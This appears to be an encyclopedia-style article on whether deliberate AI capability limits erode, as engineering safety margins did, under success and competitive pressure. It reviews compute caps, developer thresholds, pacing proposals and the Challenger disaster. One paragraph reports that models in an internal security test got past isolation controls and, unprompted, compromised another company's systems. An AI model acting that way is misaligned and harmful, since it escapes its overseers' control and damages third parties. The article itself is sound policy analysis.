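# Erosion of deliberate AI capability limits under success and competitive pressure

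## Safety margins and deliberate limits on AI

Engineers build bridges, aircraft and pressure vessels stronger than they expect to need. The difference between what a system can bear and what its use demands is its safety margin. Such margins have often shrunk after long periods without failure, sometimes until a structure collapsed. Some companies and researchers propose deliberately running artificial intelligence (AI) systems below their full ability, or below a level of ability they judge dangerous, and a few such limits are already in force. Whether these limits will erode as engineering margins did depends on what causes margins to shrink and on how closely a restriction on a computer program resembles spare steel in a bridge.

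### What a margin covers

A steel beam that fails at a load of 20 tonnes and is rated for 10 has a safety factor of 2, the ratio of its strength to the load its designers planned for, and a safety margin of 10 tonnes. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson (2006) distinguishes a factor, which is multiplicative, from a margin, which is additive. The minimum distance between aircraft in flight is a margin in this sense. In looser usage, "margin" covers both.

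It can seem odd that engineers compute loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a safety margin of 50 to 100%, as *A history of the safety factors* (2011) points out. According to Hansson, the margin covers five sources of failure: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error.

Engineers can partly measure how loads and materials vary, but they have little data on extremes such as very weak pieces of steel. Two probability curves can fit the same measurements equally well in the middle and differ greatly in the tails. Wrong theories, unknown mechanisms and plain mistakes are even harder to measure, and no calculation can account for the chance that it is itself wrong. Hansson argues that a good engineer would fit lifeboats on a new ship even if the shipbuilder's analysis showed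 that the ship was practically unsinkable and the lifeboats were a waste of money.

### Limits, thresholds and release rules

A capability limit, also called a capability handicap, is a deliberate restriction that keeps an AI system from doing everything it could, or keeps it less capable than one its developer could build.

A developer can limit what it builds by capping the computing power used in training or by slowing the pace of development. OpenAI slowed its pace in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

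A developer can instead limit which tasks a finished system may perform, how long it may act without a person's approval, and which tools it may use. Or it can limit who may use the system. Anthropic sells the same model as two products, one under each kind of limit, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

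Nobody can steal, leak or unlock an ability that no model yet has. But a limit on use or access restricts an ability that already exists, so a developer may be able to lift it just by changing settings or adding customers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the expected harm from a model by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's own interface. Restricted access brings the factor below 1. Releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can push it above 1, since anyone can then copy the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that existing rules place duties on the developers of more capable models but hardly address which customers and other users may get access to them.

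Developers usually tie their limits to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that a new severe risk begins. Thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers match levels of ability to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared twelve of these policies and found thresholds in nine, according to Anterola and colleagues. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Regulators have used computing power as a stand-in for ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic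 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds create duties for developers who cross them but do not cap computing power.

The same holds for most developers' thresholds. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can still go on sale if Google judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The firmness of a limit therefore depends less on the threshold than on the release rule, which sets the condition for relaxing the limit and who decides whether it is met. OpenAI's condition for lifting the hold on the training run was more evidence, from smaller runs and evaluations, that its models behave as intended. The company did not specify how much more evidence it needed or name anyone outside the company to judge it.

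Some release rules contain a margin in nearly the engineer's sense. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, one of the *AI Act Documents*, commit to applying a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that someone gets around. These are close to the higher loads, imperfect theory and worse materials on Hansson's list. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes drawing the line at roughly "substantial" risk to leave room before "severe". Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and calls the room this leaves its safety buffer.

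### Two pressures, and a test for judging them

Success pressure is the tendency to treat the absence of failures as proof that a limit is stricter than necessary. It can occur without competition. The engineer Henry Petroski describes it among bridge designers in *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012). Successful experience emboldens them, they forget the cautions that came with a new type of bridge, and the eventual failure surprises everyone.

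Competitive pressure is the incentive to relax a limit because rivals gain from not having it. In his encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Hansson gives the example of a tree with a large reserve of strength, which stands up better to storms but may lose the contest for light to taller, thinner neighbours. AI developers describe their position in similar terms. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

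A release rule can explicitly take both success and competition into account. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models, and the frequency and severity of related harms so far. A poorly safeguarded rival model therefore counts in favour of release, and a record of few or minor harms presumably does too. Both considerations have some merit. If the same dangerous help is freely available elsewhere, for example, withholding it protects few people. But such a rule can let a limit loosen even though nobody has made the model safer.

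A smaller safety margin can be acceptable when better knowledge compensates for it. Aircraft designers typically use lower factors of safety than other engineers because they have to limit weight. According to Autodesk's *Factors to consider when choosing a design safety factor*, this practice requires a model of the structure that is as accurate as possible and reliable data on materials.

Suppose the owner of the 20-tonne beam wants to put 14 tonnes on it. If new tests show that beams of this type actually fail at 28 tonnes, the safety factor is still 2. If the owner instead installs a scale that turns back overweight lorries, the factor drops to about 1.4, but an unforeseen load, one of the dangers the margin covered, becomes much less likely. Both are cases of justified relaxation, a reduction of a margin or limit backed by measurements, better methods or replacement safeguards. But the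 owner might have no evidence except thirty years without a collapse at 10 tonnes. That record is good evidence that the beam can carry 10 tonnes, but only weak evidence that it can carry 14. Raising the load on that basis is margin erosion, a reduction that new knowledge or new safeguards do not justify. For both steel and software, the test is whether new knowledge or safeguards have replaced the lost margin.

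Outsiders can find the test hard to apply to AI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests, and the company said it was working to reduce the false alarms. A better detector that lets more harmless requests through and stops as many harmful ones would be a justified relaxation. Making the same detector less sensitive would also lower the percentage, but that would be erosion unless another safeguard made up for it. Most users could not tell which had happened. Google's alert thresholds raise the same difficulty. If a model reaches one but Google judges it still far from the critical level, Google's response may include updating the alert threshold. That could correct an evaluation that was too easy or suppress a valid warning, and only the measurements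 behind the decision would show which.

### Where the comparison is weak

Engineers can load a beam until it breaks and write down the number. Nobody can do this for the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous, and it is not even clear what the units would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the gap between capability and control as

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t),

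where C<sub>AI</sub> stands for what an AI system can do that matters in a given deployment, and C<sub>control</sub> for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to monitor, constrain and interrupt it. This looks like load minus strength. But a beam's load and strength both come in tonnes, whereas the paper offers no common scale for its two quantities and treats the equation as "conceptual notation" only. An AI system has no factor of safety that anyone could compute.

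The equation still helps explain what a capability limit is. Ability belongs on the load side, so a capability limit is more like the posted weight limit on a bridge than like thick girders. A posted limit is much easier to change than a girder, which is a reason to expect AI limits to change more readily than structural ones.

Steel behaves much the same in a new bridge as in an old one, but AI developers can carry over less from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, takes up the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It acknowledges that such arguments are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The time that studies take adds to the difficulty. When Anthropic (2026)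 rewrote its safety framework in February, it observed that studies of biological risk, including an extensive laboratory trial, take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Safety margins are also uncertain because a model's abilities are hard to measure. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing may mean only that the testers did not find the right instructions or supply the right tools. Google concedes that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. Further testing can also change a company's conclusion about a model. In early August 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September, after more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Anthropic describes a "zone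 of ambiguity" around its biological threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that it is high.

The timing of the costs also differs. A bridge's owner pays for extra steel once, during construction, while a capability limit costs its owner sales every day through refused customers and delayed products. The safeguards around the limit also cost money to run. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Aviation is a closer parallel to AI than bridge building is, because an aircraft burns fuel to carry its extra metal on every flight.

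Finally, an AI failure may harm people far from the developer, while a falling bridge kills those on it or under it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target it. A developer's restraint also does little for people whom a rival's unrestricted model can reach, whereas a sound bridge keeps its users safe however badly the next town builds. Google says of its own framework that adopting certain safeguards would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

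## Proposals to hold AI below what it could do

### Weaker by design

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a simple capability limit in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he called "stunting". An operator stunts an AI system by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting the information that reaches it. Bostrom did not specify how much to stunt a system, and he saw a dilemma in choosing. A lightly stunted system might still be clever enough to make itself more intelligent. A heavily stunted one would be safe, but it would be ordinary software, and somebody else could still build the dangerous system a little later. He also gave no rule for when to lift the limits. Presumably the operator could switch to faster hardware whenever that seemed safe.

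Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, used human ability as the reference point for limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work people do. The media already used "artificial stupidity" for the deliberate mistakes that help a chatbot pass as a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy survey the limits of the human intellect and recommend which of them to build in. A system would get less computing power for arithmetic, for example, and perhaps some human biases. They aim to keep its abilities from exceeding people's by several orders of magnitude, so a system a hundred times better than a person at everything would arguably qualify. The developer would impose the limit and lose some of the speed and accuracy that people buy computers for.

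In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system could become extremely knowledgeable, but it would have no goals of its own and almost no means of affecting the world except its answers. Scientists could use it for research. It could also monitor ordinary AI agents, estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

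This design gives up agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of steps without supervision. Giving it up is expensive because unsupervised work is much of what AI companies now sell. Agency is also easy to add back. A user could ask the system which action would best serve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop, so somebody would still have to limit what people build around the model. Bengio and colleagues set no date or test for adding agency, although they hope the system will help researchers learn how to build more capable AI safely.

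### Caps on computing power

Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to inspect than intelligence. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, points out that chips also come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. An international agency would set caps on the computing power used to train and run models, and could later lower them. A cap on training restricts what a model can learn, and a cap on running it restricts how fast it can work or how many copies can work together. Society would forgo AGI and superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) but keep powerful tools that people direct.

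The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit the computation used to train AI. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition of states would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to chips, at least initially. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, imposes extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the treaty's threshold for a ban.

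A cap of this kind can loosen without anyone changing the number. Suppose researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what used to take 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who sees gains in computing efficiency as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Aguirre's agency could respond by lowering the caps. The draft treaty would also restrict research into AI algorithms, so governments would have to police ideas as well as data centres. It allows changes to the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so the coalition could tighten a cap that better algorithms have weakened, but anyone who finds the cap too strict could also lobby to relax it.

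### OpenAI's evolving limits

The leaders of two of the largest AI companies published proposals on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably has the aims its makers intended, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

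They propose that the limits could loosen as human abilities grow and as "confidence in safety, security, and alignment techniques increases". They also propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

As a shared measure of progress they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

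perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub> ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability would be set as a minimum perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness it. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

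O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity varies with how a model divides text into tokens, the size of its vocabulary and the choice of text. Developers could fix much of this by testing every model on the same passages and averaging over characters instead of tokens. It is harder to answer his other objection, that good prediction does not correlate cleanly with real-world risk and that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to other software. The proposed score also describes a model after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, but before reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore not restrict reinforcement learning, including the large run that OpenAI kept on hold in 2026.

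The score also does not show how far a model exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. They leave that judgement to society. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also do not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to a developer that did not. The limit also depends on human abilities, so if people count as more capable when they work with AI assistants, each better model could raise the limit on the next one.

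In a short commentary, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) says the proposal amounts to no limits at all. This is close to right about the first principle, which gives no number for the limit and generally permits loosening it, so it restricts nobody yet. The second principle would have some force, but only once somebody set the thresholds and had the authority to reject a demonstration.

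### A waiting period for self-improvement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more concerned with speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models would build the next without human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not think AI can do this yet but expects it may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

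The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a frontier model (one of the most advanced) with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the abilities of later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), and it lets a qualified agency increase the wait substantially. Häggström also quotes the shorter wait that Anthropic is trying on itself, which lasts for 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. Reece quotes Amodei as reasoning that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next and gives researchers more time to study it.

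The company gives up little during the 14 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, older models can keep helping with research, and the new one can still do safety and security work. That exemption will need some oversight, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The term "significantly greater" also needs a definition, because a developer could release many small improvements that each fall short of it, and the 14-day period would never start.

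Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control and that no progress happens during each wait. The rule would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the legal version would delay it by 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, since research with older models would continue. But Amodei presents the wait as a first step against the fastest form of the loop, which a 14-day wait would interrupt if Anthropic kept to it.

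Amodei's fifth principle is closer to OpenAI's. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes his view that the government should block new models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Amodei is also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he prefers blocking models because it creates an incentive to build safer technology. A company could end its own pause by improving its safeguards, or by persuading whoever judges them that weak safeguards were good enough, so the proposal depends heavily on the judge. Amodei suggests that new legislation could give this role to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards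 for Super Intelligence.

### The costs of restraint

Carlsmith makes a general argument for what he calls capability restraint. Making AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. If developers lack the time at each stage to make sure the next stage is safe, they will fail, and in the worst case humanity will not survive. He concludes that governments and companies should at least be "building the brakes", so that they can slow down if evidence shows they must.

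One objection is that people will die because of the delay. Amodei raises it himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He answers that progress will still seem fast. That is plausible for a wait of 14 or even 90 days, but it is a poor answer for MIRI's ban, which could keep larger models out of reach for many years. Aguirre would reply that most of the benefits people want can come from tools that are neither autonomous nor smarter than people at everything. It is unclear whether that is true of medicine, and the benefits lost under a strict cap would depend largely on the answer.

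Restraint may also give rivals an advantage. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Parekh reports that Amodei puts their lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers did not observe the legal wait, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would equal a six-month lead, though the real loss would be smaller because other research would continue in the meantime. Amodei wants stricter export controls on China alongside the rules and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Altman and Brockman similarly want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

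People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic, and uses a simple model of two countries to show why. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. Extinction has a value of 0, and survival in a world your country leads has a value of 1. If the rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, because it is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.4 times the value you place on a rival-led world (assuming you like it no better than your own). If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 times the value you place on a world that neither side dominates. Holding back is therefore better if you value such a world at more than 0.5/0.9, or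 about 0.56.

With those numbers, each side does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Trust then matters a great deal, because a country that wrongly expects its rival to race will race too. Carlsmith adds that some players may not believe in the danger and will race regardless. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expects this to happen. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he sees no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, would never agree to one.

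A single company can restrain itself without an agreement, but not for long. It can "burn a lead" by using the months it is ahead to work on safety until the lead is gone, or it can drop out of the race while the others continue. Restraint that binds everyone needs an enforcer, and Carlsmith worries most that the enforcer would gain dangerous power over AI. He also worries about ceding ground unwisely to authoritarian governments, a political backlash against badly designed rules, and "overhangs", in which progress builds up behind a limit and arrives all at once when the limit is lifted. The risk of an overhang is a reason to lift limits in small steps, but small steps are also easier to take without much evidence.

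Some critics want far more restraint. Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He favours a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to adopt them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and pulls its rivals along in that race. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates the field.

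The proposers also have money at stake. Scientific American noted that an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. On 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose about 7% as the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is hard to reconcile with the delay being a ruinous sacrifice, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI made a real sacrifice by publishing its perplexity scores. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier,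 so they would not burden small competitors. Motives can't be determined from this evidence, but self-interest matters less if someone outside the company decides when its limit may loosen.

### Which release rules a quiet record could satisfy

If a year passes in which no AI system causes serious harm but nobody learns anything new about whether the systems are safe, a good release rule would not allow a limit to be loosened. The "safety-case rule" in the table is a standard that Carlsmith finds reasonable for companies whose work might endanger everyone. These companies would have to make a case for safety at least as detailed as in nuclear power or commercial flight, and could not legally proceed until a neutral third party certified that they met clear standards.

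| Proposal | What would relax the limit | Who decides | Would a year without incidents be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunting (Bostrom); artificial stupidity (Trazzi and Yampolskiy) | No stated condition | Operator or developer | Nothing rules it out |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | No stated condition for adding agency | Developer | Nothing rules it out |
| Caps on computing power (Aguirre; MIRI) | A decision to change the figure | International agency or coalition of states | Yes, if they accept it as a reason |
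| Safety-case rule (Carlsmith) | Certified proof that the company meets clear standards | Neutral third party | No, if the standards require tests |
| Evolving limits (OpenAI) | More confidence in safety methods; growth in human abilities | Not specified | Yes, if it raises confidence |
| Capability thresholds (OpenAI) | Demonstration of sufficient safeguards | Not specified | Only if it counts as a demonstration |
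| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Matching improvements in safety and security | Possibly a federal agency | No, if the agency requires actual improvements |
| Legal wait (Amodei) | 60 to 90 days pass | The law; an agency may lengthen the wait | The wait ends with time alone |
| Anthropic's trial wait | 14 days pass | Anthropic | The wait ends with time alone |

OpenAI's first principle is the most vulnerable to erosion. After a year without incidents, its executives could sincerely report more confidence and raise the limit, though nobody had tested anything. The rules that require safeguards are better, but a company might cite the same year as evidence that its safeguards work, when perhaps nobody had seriously attacked them. Only a rule that names the tests in advance would force the company to find out whether the safeguards work.

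A different weakness of the waits is that they end on schedule even if researchers have found something alarming, unless the agency or the company steps in. A run of good luck doesn't shorten a 14-day wait, but it could affect how long the next one is, or whether there is one. Amodei has talked about making Anthropic's wait longer, but he calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, and after several uneventful waits someone could reasonably question the purpose of the experiment.

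## What a period without failures does and does not show

An uneventful year is some evidence of safety, and it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose a structure has the same chance p of failing every year, and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of n years without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is so high that this chance falls below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, and statisticians reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest value they cannot reject is

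p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>,

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

For twenty years without a failure, the formula gives about 14%, so the record is still compatible with a bridge that fails about once every seven years. It is strong evidence against a rate of once every five years, because a bridge with that rate would have only about a 1% chance of lasting twenty years without a failure. But showing from the record alone that the yearly chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one.

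Most bridges have a far lower than 14% chance of failing in a given year, and engineers have good reasons to think so, such as load calculations and tests on steel. Twenty years without a failure add very little to those reasons. Success pressure leads people to treat the twenty years as the main evidence.

### How far a margin can shrink unnoticed

The chance of failure can also change enormously without affecting the record. Suppose a bridge's strength and the heaviest load it meets each year both vary by about 10%, and that both are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let F be the factor of safety, here the typical strength divided by the typical yearly peak load. The bridge fails in any year when the load exceeds the strength. The difference between the two logarithms averages ln F, and its standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141. Engineers call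 the ratio of these two numbers the reliability index:

β = ln F / 0.141.

The number β is the distance between the average year and failure, in standard deviations. The yearly chance of failure is the area under the bell curve more than β standard deviations below the average.

| Factor of safety | Reliability index | Yearly chance of failure | Chance of twenty clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.9 | 5 in 10 million | over 99.99% |
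| 1.75 | 4.0 | 4 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 2 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 6 in 100 | 31% |

Cutting the safety factor from 2.0 to 1.5 makes failure some 4,000 times more likely, yet the bridge still has a 96% chance of lasting twenty years without failing. An owner who spent twenty years at each of the first three levels would probably see no failures in those sixty years, and might well take that record as grounds for lowering the factor to 1.25. The bridge would then have about a two-in-three chance of collapsing within the next twenty years.

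The calculation behind the table gives the bridge a new random strength every year, although a strong bridge stays strong, which makes a long clean record slightly more likely than the table suggests. The calculation also leaves out rust, growing traffic and human error, and it assumes that strength and load follow a bell curve even at extreme values, where there are hardly any data. If strength and load each varied by 15% instead of 10%, the chance of failure at a factor of 2.0 would be about a thousand times higher. The table is therefore unsuitable for rating a real bridge. The general pattern depends less on these assumptions, because a clean record is likely whenever the yearly chance of failure is well below one divided by the number of years.

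Success can also mislead people who have never seen the original calculations. In *Success Through Failure*, Petroski imagines that the Titanic missed the iceberg and kept crossing the Atlantic for years. He thinks rival companies would have built copies with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats, until one of them hit an iceberg.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. By the formula above, 24 flights without such a loss rule out only failure rates above about 12% per flight.

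The fault was in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, with the second ring as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test had shown that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable, but it was not changed.

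On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall decided it could no longer count on the backup ring, so it reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before a launch.

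After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA relied on this margin of about 5% to accept erosion as a normal part of flight. The limit on acceptable damage had risen from zero to 0.090 inches in a little over two years.

The new calculation behind this change applied only to a ring that had sealed properly to begin with, so the relaxation was less justified than it looks. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring held, although gas had started to erode it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, put a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for all six flights that followed. He told the Commission that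 a constraint obliged his team to check whether new damage lay within their "experience base", which grew with each damaged ring that came back.

The flights without damage helped show that cold was a risk once they were compared by temperature with the damaged flights. Challenger took off with its joints at 31°F. The night before, managers and engineers had discussed whether cold weather would stiffen the rings. They looked at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. When the Commission included those, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. In Thiokol's bench tests, too, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, while one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

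*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, describes how widely people at NASA disagreed about the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of 24 safe flights in a row could hardly settle the disagreement, because such a run had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a nearly 100% chance if the managers were. Records of other solid-fuel rockets were more useful. A NASA safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100.

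Feynman also objected to officials' use of the term "safety factor". Erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius on one flight, and in an experiment a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The designers did not plan for any cracking, so the bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing.

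He found that standards had slipped in the same way for the shuttle's main engines. At first, NASA wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time. For one set of turbine blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found cracks in a sample. Some at NASA then argued that a blade had failed only if it broke, not if it cracked, and by that definition no engine had failed.

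The shuttle's flight software was an exception. A separate team tested every change as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious, even though an error in a test hurts nobody. Feynman saw no decline in standards there. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back on these expensive tests, mainly because the tests had been successful and so seemed unnecessary this late in the programme.

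### Explaining the drift

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the launch as a result of the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from the rules as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She rejected the explanation that somebody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account, the people who approved the launch were competent, followed procedure and sincerely believed it was safe. Over the years, the burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to fly to those who wanted to wait.

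In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), management researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken give more weight to deliberate efforts to economize. After repeated success, managers see a safety margin as waste. They trim it to save time or money, the next success seems to prove them right, and they trim again. They learn where to stop only when something fails.

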